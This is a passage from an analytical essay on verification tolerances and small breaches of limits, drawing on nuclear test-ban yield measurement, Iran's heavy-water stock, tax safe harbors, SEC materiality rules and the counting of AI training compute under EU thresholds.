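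The administration applied a different burden of proof. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and "Right now we don't have that." The director said this was why the administration called a violation likely. Demanding proof of compliance is guarded acceptance, which a government may reasonably choose when the stakes are high. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, however, it would clear only readings up to 84 kilotons. A test measured at 100 kilotons would not be cleared, but that falls far short of showing that it probably broke the limit.

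### The skeptics' case

The skeptics also had an argument that did not depend on the bias correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that waves from explosions at the same site pass through the same rock. Any bias therefore affects every test there equally, so analysts can compare Soviet tests at one site with each other quite accurately. By that comparison, tests at the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. Either the later tests were near 300 kilotons, or the earlier ones were below 75 and the Soviet Union had used only half of its allowance for almost three years. Heritage found the second possibility incredible because, in its view, the Soviet government habitually stretched its agreements.

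Heritage added that the Soviet Union was deploying new missile warheads in the megaton range and was unlikely to have done so without tests well above 150 kilotons. It conceded that nobody could prove a violation scientifically, but argued that the pattern of tests, the military incentives and the Soviet record on other treaties allowed "informed and reasonable judgments".

The comparison within one site is sound, but it shows only that yields rose, not from what level. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the Soviets were already testing at the limit in 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved larger tests there from their Arctic site. It also observed that a government that had been cheating would have been unwise to let Americans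 calibrate the site, as Moscow had by then agreed to do, because a better formula for estimating yields can also be applied to old recordings.

The military argument is weaker still. Both countries carried out large tests in the almost two years between signing the treaty and observing it. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that the United States had obtained the data for its new warheads just before the limit took effect and normally assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

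Heritage also argued that the treaty should be distrusted because the Soviets would be in compliance only if the uncertainty were close to a factor of four. But LONGSHOT had already shown an error of nearly that size.

### Does random error leave room to cheat?

A Pentagon official told two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. With that factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and the chance that three such tests would all be estimated that low is 1 in 64,000. The official's statement misleadingly made it sound as if the Soviets could test at twice the limit without detection.

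The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from this that random error is no use to a cheater, because a country cannot choose the direction of the error and a test over the limit is as likely to look larger than it was as smaller. A smaller breach, with a test at 200 kilotons, gives the cheater better odds under the same model. On the logarithmic scale, a factor of two corresponds to a standard uncertainty of ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.354. The distance from 200 down to 150 is ln(200/150) = 0.288, or 0.81 standard uncertainties, so the test has a 21% chance of being measured below the limit. The chance that five such tests in a row would all be measured below it is 0.04%. The table repeats the calculation for better measurements and adds the decision points for 95% confidence.

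| Uncertainty factor | Chance that a 200-kiloton test reads below 150 | Chance that five in a row do | Highest reading that shows compliance (kilotons) | Lowest reading that shows a breach (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0.04% | 84 | 268 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.0004% | 107 | 211 |
| 1.3 | 1.6% | about 1 in a billion | 120 | 187 |

These odds slightly overstate the danger to a cheater, because a reading above 150 kilotons may still be too low to support a credible accusation. If the accuser waits for a reading of 268, a 200-kiloton test has an 80% chance of escaping accusation, and five such tests have a 32% chance of all escaping. A country that obeys the limit can also get readings well above it. The office calculated that 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 or more.

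The solution is to judge the whole series of tests together. If random errors are independent, averaging 20 readings (on the logarithmic scale) divides the uncertainty by about 4.5, so an average above 171 kilotons shows a breach with 95% confidence. If a country tested 20 times at 200 kilotons, its average reading would exceed 171 kilotons about 98% of the time. Analysts at Livermore used this kind of analysis and found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

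Unlike random error, systematic error does not shrink with averaging. If the monitoring side underestimates every test by a quarter and the testing country knows it, that country can test at 200 kilotons indefinitely while its measured average stays at 150. If the critics were right about the bias, the Soviet Union had no such opportunity, because American estimates overstated the size of its tests.

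The argument also holds much better for a program of tests than for a single test. The office conceded that a country might risk one or two tests slightly over the limit and, if caught, use the slight-breach understanding to excuse them as accidents. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted this risk, reasoning that an isolated test over the limit would bring little military advantage. A compute treaty could not rely on the same reasoning, because a single training run over the limit is enough to produce the prohibited model.

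### How the factor fell from 2 toward 1.3

Seismologists could reduce random error by combining yield estimates from P waves with estimates from Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, and Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface. The errors in these estimates are largely independent, so they partly cancel out. If each method alone has a factor-of-two uncertainty, combining two methods reduces it to a factor of 2^(1/√2), or about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5.

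At the Nevada site, the uncertainty factor was 1.45 for P waves alone, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for a measure based on surface waves. Combining the three methods, weighted by their precision, lowered the factor to 1.33, and even the surface-wave measure contributed slightly to the improvement.

Combining methods does not remove the bias between test sites. To remove it, scientists had to calibrate the Soviet site by recording explosions there whose yields they knew from another source. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combined seismic methods could measure large Soviet tests within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration and 1.3 with it.

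Under the 1974 treaty's calibration procedure, each side would give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and their opposition helped keep the treaty's main remedy for poor measurement from taking effect. Heritage made the fair objection that the Soviets could supply false yields under the procedure.

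An independent measurement on site could answer that objection. The Reagan administration favored CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. The administration put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, about the same as the estimate for calibrated seismic methods. But at a depth of 700 meters, misjudging the distance between the cable and the explosion by one meter can change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

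In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. At the American test in Nevada on August 17, CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, showed 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that CORRTEX had shown an American violation, while Soviet seismographs showed 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department had already declared that the test conformed to the treaty. The CORRTEX readings did not rule that out, since 163 is only 16% above 140, well within a factor of 1.3. But the United States was now asking for the benefit of the doubt, which it had refused to give the Soviet Union.

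For the Soviet test on September 14, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty factor was 1.62 at 95% confidence, so the true yield could have been anywhere from 70 to 183 kilotons on the seismic evidence alone. One close match is weak evidence about random error, which could be small by chance in any single test. It is better evidence about the bias, because the uncorrected Nevada formula would probably have given a figure two or three times too high.

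The treaty's new verification rules allowed on-site measurement of any test above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved ratification unanimously in September 1990, and Hafemeister says President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge of a likely violation that year. Van der Vink and Paine describe a more guarded change, in which the administration wrote that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. They also argue that officials had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Both had a stake in the dispute, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a ban. But Hafemeister gives a similar account from inside the government.

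Ifft, the deputy US negotiator in 1974, wrote decades later in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it was still unknown whether the Soviets had exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose. Ifft was also unsure how often the United States had exceeded the limit by accident.

### Breaches that nobody disputed

Arms inspectors sometimes find a breach that is certain but small. In one breach of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the Soviets briefly parked some missiles and launchers just outside two of the sites where they were to be destroyed. The two countries redrew the sites' boundaries. The Soviets also moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in violation of the treaty, and changed their practice after talks in a joint commission. Hafemeister considers these breaches militarily insignificant compared with the 1,846 missiles the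 Soviets destroyed.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the US Senate that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Secretary of State James Baker extended this standard in 1992, saying that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations. His addition addresses the weakness of a rule that excuses small breaches one at a time.

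In 2016, Iran's stock of heavy water twice slightly exceeded the amount set out in the 2015 nuclear deal. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, which can make it easier to produce plutonium for weapons. The deal required Iran to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which it estimated at 130 tonnes until a redesigned reactor entered service. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured the stock directly. In February 2016 the IAEA reported that the stock had reached 130.9 tonnes and that Iran had shipped out 20 tonnes a week later. In November the agency reported 130.1 tonnes, an excess of less than 0.1%. Its director general expressed concern, and Iran sent 11 tonnes abroad within weeks.

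Neither side disputed the measurement. The law was open to argument, because the deal called 130 tonnes an estimate of Iran's needs, but shipping out the excess made it unnecessary to settle that argument. Shipping it out was less effective at preventing a repeat, since Iran kept producing heavy water and exceeded 130 tonnes twice in a year.

Iran could remove the excess and keep the rest of its stock, but an explosion that exceeds the limit can't be undone. A training run that exceeds a compute limit may be partly reversible. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so a developer that went over the limit might be able to delete the final version and return to a copy from before that point. The prohibited computation would still have taken place, so a treaty would have to specify whether this cures the breach.

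## Safe harbors, de minimis rules and materiality in tax and securities law

Tax and securities lawyers, like the parties to the Iran deal, often have to decide what a limit means or whether a small excess matters. They seldom have to account for instrument error, because a company can usually count its dollars exactly.

Baker and Raskolnikov distinguish vague law, such as a duty to act reasonably, from clear law that is hard to apply to particular facts. Speed cameras and fuel tests involve clear law and uncertain facts. Safe harbors mostly help with vague law. De minimis rules and materiality tests apply when the facts are clear and include an error that may be too small to matter.

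### Safe harbors, sure shipwrecks and bright lines

Meeting the terms of a safe harbor ensures compliance, but conduct outside it can also be legal. The OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, explained this when it issued safe harbors under a 1977 law against paying for patient referrals. Some health care businesses asked for time to restructure arrangements that they considered legal but that fitted none of the safe harbors. The office replied that its regulation "does not make conduct illegal". An arrangement that was unlawful after the regulation would have been unlawful at any time since 1977.

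A sure shipwreck is the reverse of a safe harbor. It specifies conduct that always breaks the law and leaves open whether other conduct does. The term comes from the law professor Susan Morse's article *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), which contrasts the two devices. A bright-line limit combines the two by using one number to separate all lawful conduct from all unlawful conduct.

*Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) reports Morse's example of a government that tells lobbyists it will not question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. Suppose the underlying law bans only "improper" hospitality. The table compares that safe harbor with the two alternatives.

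| Rule added to the ban | A $6 meal | A $15 meal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor up to $10 | Lawful | Depends on the circumstances |
| Sure shipwreck above $10 | Depends on the circumstances | Unlawful |
| Bright line at $10 | Lawful | Unlawful |

A lawmaker could also combine a safe harbor for meals up to $10 with a sure shipwreck for meals above $50. Meals between the two figures would then need case-by-case judgment, much like readings in ISO's "uncertainty zone", which prove neither conformity nor a breach. But the price of the lobbyist's meal may be known exactly. If it is $30, the uncertainty is about whether a $30 meal is improper, and measuring the price more accurately would not reduce it.

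None of these rules settles a dispute about the amount itself. If the bill was unclear and the meal cost either $9.80 or $10.20, the government has the usual difficulty of telling which side of the limit it fell on. This matters less with a safe harbor than with a bright line, because a lobbyist who spent $10.20 can still argue that the meal was proper.

US regulators have tried several of these designs in interpreting a single phrase. Congress imposed heavy taxes on American companies that move their legal home abroad, except for those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. Regulators first interpreted "substantial" with a list of factors and a safe harbor, then dropped the safe harbor and kept the factors. Finally, they replaced the factors with a bright-line rule that requires at least 25% of the group's employees, assets and income to be in the new country. A company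 with 24% fails this test, though it could have argued its case under the earlier versions.

Lawyers can't always tell from the label what kind of provision they are reading. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found the phrase "safe harbor" in only a handful of section titles in the US Code, but in the annotations to hundreds of sections. Judges and officials, rather than Congress, usually decide to call a provision a safe harbor. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not create a safe harbor for AI models below it, although it is easy to misread as one. The Commission can still designate those models as systemic-risk models on other grounds.

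### Why people move to the edge

Morse argues that safe harbors and sure shipwrecks give people different incentives. *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), a short blog post about the 2016 article, calls this claim bold. With the $10 safe harbor, Morse expects lobbyists to converge on spending $10, "no more and no less", because those who used to spend $15 can remove all their legal risk by cutting back to $10, while those who spent $6 out of caution can go up to $10 without any risk.

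A sure shipwreck above $10 would force the lobbyists who spent $15 to cut back, and some would go well below $10 because a $10 meal could still be improper. Those who spent $6 would have no new reason to spend more. The sure shipwreck is therefore better if the government wants to hold down spending, while the safe harbor is better if it mainly wants to spare honest people from worry and accepts that cautious lobbyists will spend more.

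Some evidence suggests that real institutions behave like these lobbyists. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education policies would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The figures have no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the fall, but it seems unlikely that the share stopped almost exactly at the agency's number by chance. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

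The Texas rule allowed a district to have 12% of its students in special education, but administrators kept the share lower to avoid an audit, and children who might have received help went without it. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, Morse (2025) calls this collateral harm and thinks it is most likely when an intermediary, such as a school district or an employer, applies the safe harbor to other people.

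Intermediaries may also treat a safe harbor as a bright line to save money. American employers can use E-Verify, a government database, to check whether a new employee may legally work, and they face no penalty if the result later proves wrong. Some employers may refuse anyone the database does not confirm, because checking documents would require trained staff. They may do so even when a misspelled name caused the failure and a green card would prove eligibility.

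College sports show how an intermediary can choose who loses out when it complies with a safe harbor. In the 1990s the US Department of Education told colleges that it would consider their sports programs nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those of the student body. A college with equal numbers of male and female students but 300 male and 200 female athletes could meet this test by adding 100 places for women or by cutting 100 places for men. Some colleges cut men's teams, and they tended to choose wrestling and gymnastics, which had fewer powerful supporters than football.

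Morse chose these cases to illustrate the harm, so they do not show how often it occurs. Safe harbors also have benefits that are harder to see, such as avoided audits and lawsuits. Morse does not want to abolish safe harbors and calls them "invaluable administrative tools", but thinks courts should sometimes strike one down when it produces an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled.

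### Safe harbors in tax law

Cauble (2015), in *Safe Harbors in Tax Law*, noted that safe harbors are found throughout tax law but that nobody had fully explained why. Cauble compared them with ordinary rules, which fix the answer in advance, and with standards, which leave it to later judgment. A safe harbor combines a rule for the clear cases with a standard for the rest. Commentators wanted more clarity in areas such as political campaigning by tax-exempt organizations, where the line between permitted and forbidden activity is hard to draw.

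Safe harbors make tax law longer, but Cauble (2019), in *Superficial Proxies for Simplicity in Tax Law*, argues that length is a poor measure of complexity. When officials delete a regulation or decline to issue guidance, taxpayers still have to obey the underlying law, and they may be less certain what it requires. By the same reasoning, adding a safe harbor can save work, because a taxpayer who meets its terms need not investigate the underlying vague standard. A compute treaty could include a safe harbor that approves a particular method of counting operations.

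### The estimated-tax rule

Americans have to pay income tax during the year in which they earn the income. Employers withhold it from wages, and people with other income generally make four equal payments. Anyone who pays too little by these deadlines may owe a penalty, which works much like interest on the late amount. But Justia's *Estimated Tax Penalties & Legal Obligations* points out that many people find it difficult to calculate their income precisely before the year is over.

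The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, therefore gives taxpayers more than one way to avoid the penalty. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 2210* for the 2025 tax year, a taxpayer generally had to prepay the smaller of these amounts:

- 90% of the tax for 2025;
- 100% of the tax for 2024, or 110% if adjusted gross income in 2024 was above $150,000.

Adjusted gross income is income after certain deductions, and the cut-off is $75,000 for married people who file separately. A taxpayer who owes less than $1,000 at the end also pays no penalty, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 306, Penalty for underpayment of estimated tax*.

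Suppose a self-employed designer earned less than $150,000 in 2024 and owed $20,000 in tax. The designer's 2025 income depends on a few big clients and could rise or fall sharply. The table shows what happens if the designer prepays $20,000 on time.

| Tax for 2025 | 90% of that tax | Prepayment needed to avoid a penalty | Result of prepaying $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $10,800 | $10,800 | $8,000 refund |
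| $20,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | Nothing owed |
| $40,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 owed, no penalty |

The designer is safe in every row because the $20,000 depends only on the 2024 tax return. The other test requires prepaying 90% of the 2025 tax, which the designer would have to forecast. If the designer had expected a bill of $12,000 and prepaid $10,800, a final bill of $14,000 would have brought a penalty, because the required prepayment would have risen to $12,600 and the $3,200 still owed would have exceeded the $1,000 exception.

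Last year's tax is a poor estimate of this year's. In the last row, using it lets the designer pay half the bill late without a penalty. It gives certainty because the taxpayer already knows the figure, and nothing that happens during the year can change it. The drawback is greatest in a bad year, when the designer prepays $8,000 too much and has to wait for a refund.

The last-year option fits the definition of a safe harbor if the basic duty is to prepay 90% of this year's tax. Meeting it is sufficient but not necessary, because the designer could meet the 90% test instead. A taxpayer who fails every test generally cannot argue that the payments were reasonable, although there are exceptions, including one for people with uneven income. Together, the tests are therefore closer to a bright line than the OIG's safe harbors are.

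The 90% test comes closest to a measurement tolerance, since its 10% allowance covers errors in a forecast. The IRS widened the allowance for 2018, when a major tax reform took effect and many people had trouble working out how much their employers should withhold. It lowered the threshold from 90% to 85%, as The Tax Adviser reported, and soon afterwards to 80%. But taxpayers do not have to show that a shortfall came from a forecasting error, so someone who knows the exact bill in advance may prepay 90% of it and keep the rest until the final deadline.

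The 110% rule also creates a sudden jump. Suppose two people each owed $25,000 in tax for 2024, but one had an adjusted gross income of $150,000 and the other $150,001. To rely on last year's tax, the first must prepay $25,000 and the second $27,500. Lawmakers could phase in the increase, but that would make the rule longer. In a 2019 article, Cauble defends longer rules when they prevent small differences from having large tax effects, because people who act before checking the law are more likely to be caught out by a sudden jump.

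The $1,000 exception is a de minimis rule. It removes the penalty but not the tax owed, and it depends on a fixed amount instead of a percentage. It helps people with tax bills below $10,000, for whom a 10% shortfall would be less than $1,000. On a $5,000 bill, an unpaid balance of $950 is 19% of the tax, nearly twice the shortfall the 90% test would allow. On a $50,000 bill, the same balance is 1.9%, and the taxpayer would pass the 90% test anyway. The exception saves the IRS from collecting very small penalties, which is the usual reason for a de minimis rule.

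### When is a 4% error material?

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to publish financial statements, but they need not apply accounting standards to "immaterial items". Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test is vague, and by the 1990s many accountants simply assumed that an error below 5% was immaterial unless it involved something especially bad, such as theft by senior managers.

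Some companies treated the 5% shortcut as a safe harbor, although no law had made it one. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Levitt said these companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as too small to matter.

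The SEC responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission. In its main example, errors raise net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents, also 4%. Managers and their auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is misstated by more than 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning, writing that a percentage may serve as a first step but that relying on it alone has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

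A two-cent error can matter a great deal to investors. Suppose the company earned 50 cents per share but reported 52, and analysts expected 51. The 4% error has turned a disappointing result into a good one. The staff listed other circumstances that could make a small error material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses or hides a breach of a loan agreement. Each of these involves another threshold, and an error's percentage size does not show whether the error moved the company across it.

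The bulletin makes some room for measurement error. One factor is whether the figure can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and how imprecise any estimate is. The staff cited an accounting standard that compares unpaid bills with the likely cost of lawsuits. A company can add up its unpaid bills, so a $400,000 mistake in them may be material. The same difference in its estimated lawsuit losses may be trivial, because nobody could have estimated them that closely.

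The staff also told companies to consider each error separately and then all of them together, because several small errors may be material in combination. Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but investors still get a false picture of how much it sells. Small errors can also accumulate over the years. If a company earns $100 million a year and overstates its profit by $1 million each year, each year's error is only 1%. After six years the overstatement totals $6 million, and correcting it all at once would take 6% off a year's profit.

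### Deliberate small errors

The staff considered intent potentially strong evidence that an error is material, though intent does not automatically make it so. Managers who falsify a figure to improve the reported result presumably expect investors to care about the difference. This inference is sensible but uncertain, because managers may misjudge what investors care about.

US securities law separately requires companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error is material. A deliberate error can therefore be unlawful even if no investor would care about it. To judge whether books meet this standard, SEC staff suggested that companies consider how an error arose, how significant it is, how much correcting it would cost and how clear the accounting rule was. Ordinary clerical slips will usually be acceptable, and a company need not spend thousands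 of dollars to correct an error worth hundreds. An auditor who finds a deliberate falsification must make sure that the company's audit committee knows about it, even if the amount is immaterial, unless the falsification is clearly inconsequential.

This approach leaves companies with less certainty. A company with an unintentional 4% error cannot look up whether it must correct the error, and two careful auditors may disagree. The bulletin cites research that found auditors' judgments were not uniform. The board that sets US accounting standards had nevertheless declined to adopt general numerical guides, reasoning that only people with all the facts can judge materiality. The SEC staff encouraged companies to consult them early about unusual transactions, which gives companies that do so some certainty.

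### Rule 508 and honest mistakes

Companies normally have to register securities with the SEC before selling them. The SEC's Regulation D exempts certain smaller or private sales if the seller meets certain conditions. CertFuel's study lesson *Insignificant Deviations From Regulation D* explains that if minor mistakes were never excused, a company could lose its exemption for the whole sale over one administrative slip. Buyers might then be able to demand their money back.

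Rule 508, set out in the SEC's *17 CFR 230.508* (1989), prevents this for minor mistakes. A company keeps its exemption for a sale to a particular buyer if it can show that:

- the condition it broke was not meant to protect that buyer;
- the failure was insignificant to the offering as a whole;
- it made a good-faith and reasonable attempt to meet all the conditions.

The company carries the burden of proof on each point. The rule was still in force in August 2026, and the SEC had last amended it in 2016. The company's knowledge also matters under the SEC's similar rule for crowdfunding, *Insignificant deviations from a term, condition or requirement of this part*. A company can be excused for a failure by the website that handled the sale, unless the company knew of the failure.

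Rule 508 does not excuse breaches of the numerical caps. One exemption allows a company to raise at most $10 million in a year, and another allows at most 35 buyers who are not wealthy or professional investors. The SEC always counts a breach of either cap as significant, along with a breach of the ban on public advertising. A company that raises $10.1 million under the first exemption is 1% over the cap, but it cannot use Rule 508 even if it made an honest mistake. This strictness is easier to justify for dollars and buyers than for quantities that are hard to measure, because a careful company can count them exactly and stop before exceeding the cap.

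Even when Rule 508 preserves a company's exemption against a buyer's claim, the SEC can still take action over the breach. Lawmakers can therefore remove the ruinous consequences of a small breach while leaving a regulator free to respond to carelessness.

### A company that is always 4% off

Suppose a company's managers know these rules and deliberately keep every figure 4% away from the correct one, in their own favor. They do nothing wrong if they prepay 96% of their personal income tax each year, because the test requires only 90% and their motives are irrelevant. But the allowance covers only late payment, so they could not also report 4% less income than they earned.

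The same habit badly distorts the profit in the company's accounts. If true revenue is $100 million and true costs are $90 million, profit is $10 million. Raising revenue by 4% and lowering costs by 4%, both within the old 5% rule of thumb, gives $104 million and $86.4 million, so the company reports a profit of $17.6 million, which is 76% too high.

The managers might instead overstate only the profit, by 4% a year. If true profit grows by 3% in the first year of the deception, reported growth is about 7%. In later years reported growth matches true growth, because both years' figures are inflated by the same percentage. But if the managers stop, a year of 3% growth will appear as a fall of about 1%. They therefore have a reason to keep the 4% overstatement in the accounts permanently. Under Bulletin 99, the false trend and the deliberate falsification would both count against them.

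Rule 508 would not help them either. If they raised $10.4 million under the $10 million cap, the excess would count as significant whatever their reasons. If they deliberately broke another condition in a small way, they would fail the good-faith test.

| | Estimated-tax tests | $1,000 exception | Bulletin 99 | Rule 508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people know the answer in advance? | Yes, if they use last year's tax | Only if they can forecast this year's tax | Often not | Only for the breaches it never excuses |
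| Does intent matter? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do small breaches add up? | Not from year to year | Not from year to year | Yes, within and across years | Judged against the whole offering |
| Deliberate 4% deviation | Allowed | Allowed if under $1,000 | May be material, and may be unlawful even if it is not | Not excused |

The 1974 understanding on slight breaches of the nuclear test limit also depended on intent, and it capped the number of breaches but not their combined size.

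The tax rules can ignore intent because little harm results when people use the whole allowance. If every taxpayer prepaid 90% of their tax, the government would get the remaining 10% a few months late. But investors could not trust any company's accounts if every company inflated its profit by 4%. In Texas, many school districts used a published allowance, which may have deprived children of support. A lawmaker should therefore ask how much harm would result if everyone used an allowance in full before publishing one that disregards intent.

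Small breaches should be added together only if they remain uncorrected. A taxpayer who is $950 short every year for ten years never owes more than $950 at a time, because each year's final payment clears the debt. A company that overstates a $100 million profit by 1% every year for ten years, and never corrects it, has overstated its total profit by $10 million.

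## How uncertain a count of training compute is

Developers calculate the number of operations in a training run from a few other figures, rather than counting the operations one by one. They know some of these figures precisely and estimate others. They also have to decide which of their computing work to include, and that decision can change the total more than any measurement error.

### Two ways to calculate the total

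The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for checking a model against the EU's thresholds. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The hardware method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

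Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds and *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. *U* is utilization, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and averages 40% of it. Multiplying the four figures gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit in the opening case.

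The architecture method starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. If the developer's model has 150 billion parameters and trains on 11 trillion tokens, the total is again 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

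The factor of six applies to dense transformers, the standard design for language models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and *P* should count only those. The formula also leaves out extra operations that long texts require. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes their effect as usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

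### Known inputs and guessed inputs

A developer knows how many parameters its model has and how many tokens it trained on, and its records show how many chips it used and for how long. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the chip's peak speed, but this depends on the number format and typically doubles when the number of bits in each number is halved. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an inspector who assumes 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit ones will calculate half the true total, if utilization is the same.

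Utilization is the hardest input for an outsider to know. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilization for language models at 20% to 60%. If an inspector assumes 40%, the true total could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the estimate.

Developers can measure utilization, but a common way of doing so undermines the comparison between the two methods. "Model FLOP utilization" compares the number of tokens that the chips process per second with the number they could process at peak speed. For a dense transformer, that makes

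*U* = 6*PD* / (*N* × *L* × *H*).

When the developer puts this *U* into the hardware formula, everything cancels except 6*PD*. The two methods then give the same number, even if the developer has misreported the number of tokens. Their agreement is evidence that the count is right only if the utilization figure comes from a separate measurement, such as the chips' activity logs.

The methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were probably more than a factor of two apart. Part of the gap may come from a difference in scope rather than measurement error, because a hardware estimate can include work that the architecture formula omits.

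### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission interprets this as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count, which includes all the compute a developer uses on a project before the final system exists. It would exempt free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

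| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Generating publicly available synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count, unless the developer itself released the data recently |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Does not count | Counts if part of the project, though basic research is a gray area |
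| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Counts under their general rule |
| Recomputing results to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, under the guidelines it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the samples can take more compute than training on them. Suppose the generating model is as large as the one being trained and all samples are equally long. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If each sample were one token long, generating 100 would take 200 operations per parameter and training on ten would take 60. The total is 260, compared with 80 if the developer counted generation only for the ten samples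 it kept.

The difference can be much larger when a model learns from its own trial and error. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Leaving out the search would reduce the total more than 500-fold. They would count the search because it depends on the current state of the model, and its results would be much less useful for training another model. But they would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, which the Commission counts if the data is private.

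In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 plus the compute used to generate any private training data. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the teacher's training compute also counts, so the total is at least 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the limit. They consider distillation the most important loophole and point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers.

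Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes their training. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, also excludes this training. The Forum agrees with Casper and colleagues that free public resources should not count. But Casper and colleagues object that the Forum's advice and the Commission's draft between them exclude recomputation and discarded branches of development, which would let developers hide much of their work.

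The loophole would be narrower under a treaty that prohibits large runs than under the EU's rules. A teacher model trained above the limit would be illegal, so a developer could not use the exclusion to hide a prohibited run. But the exclusion would still let the developer build a series of models, each within the limit and each learning from the one before.

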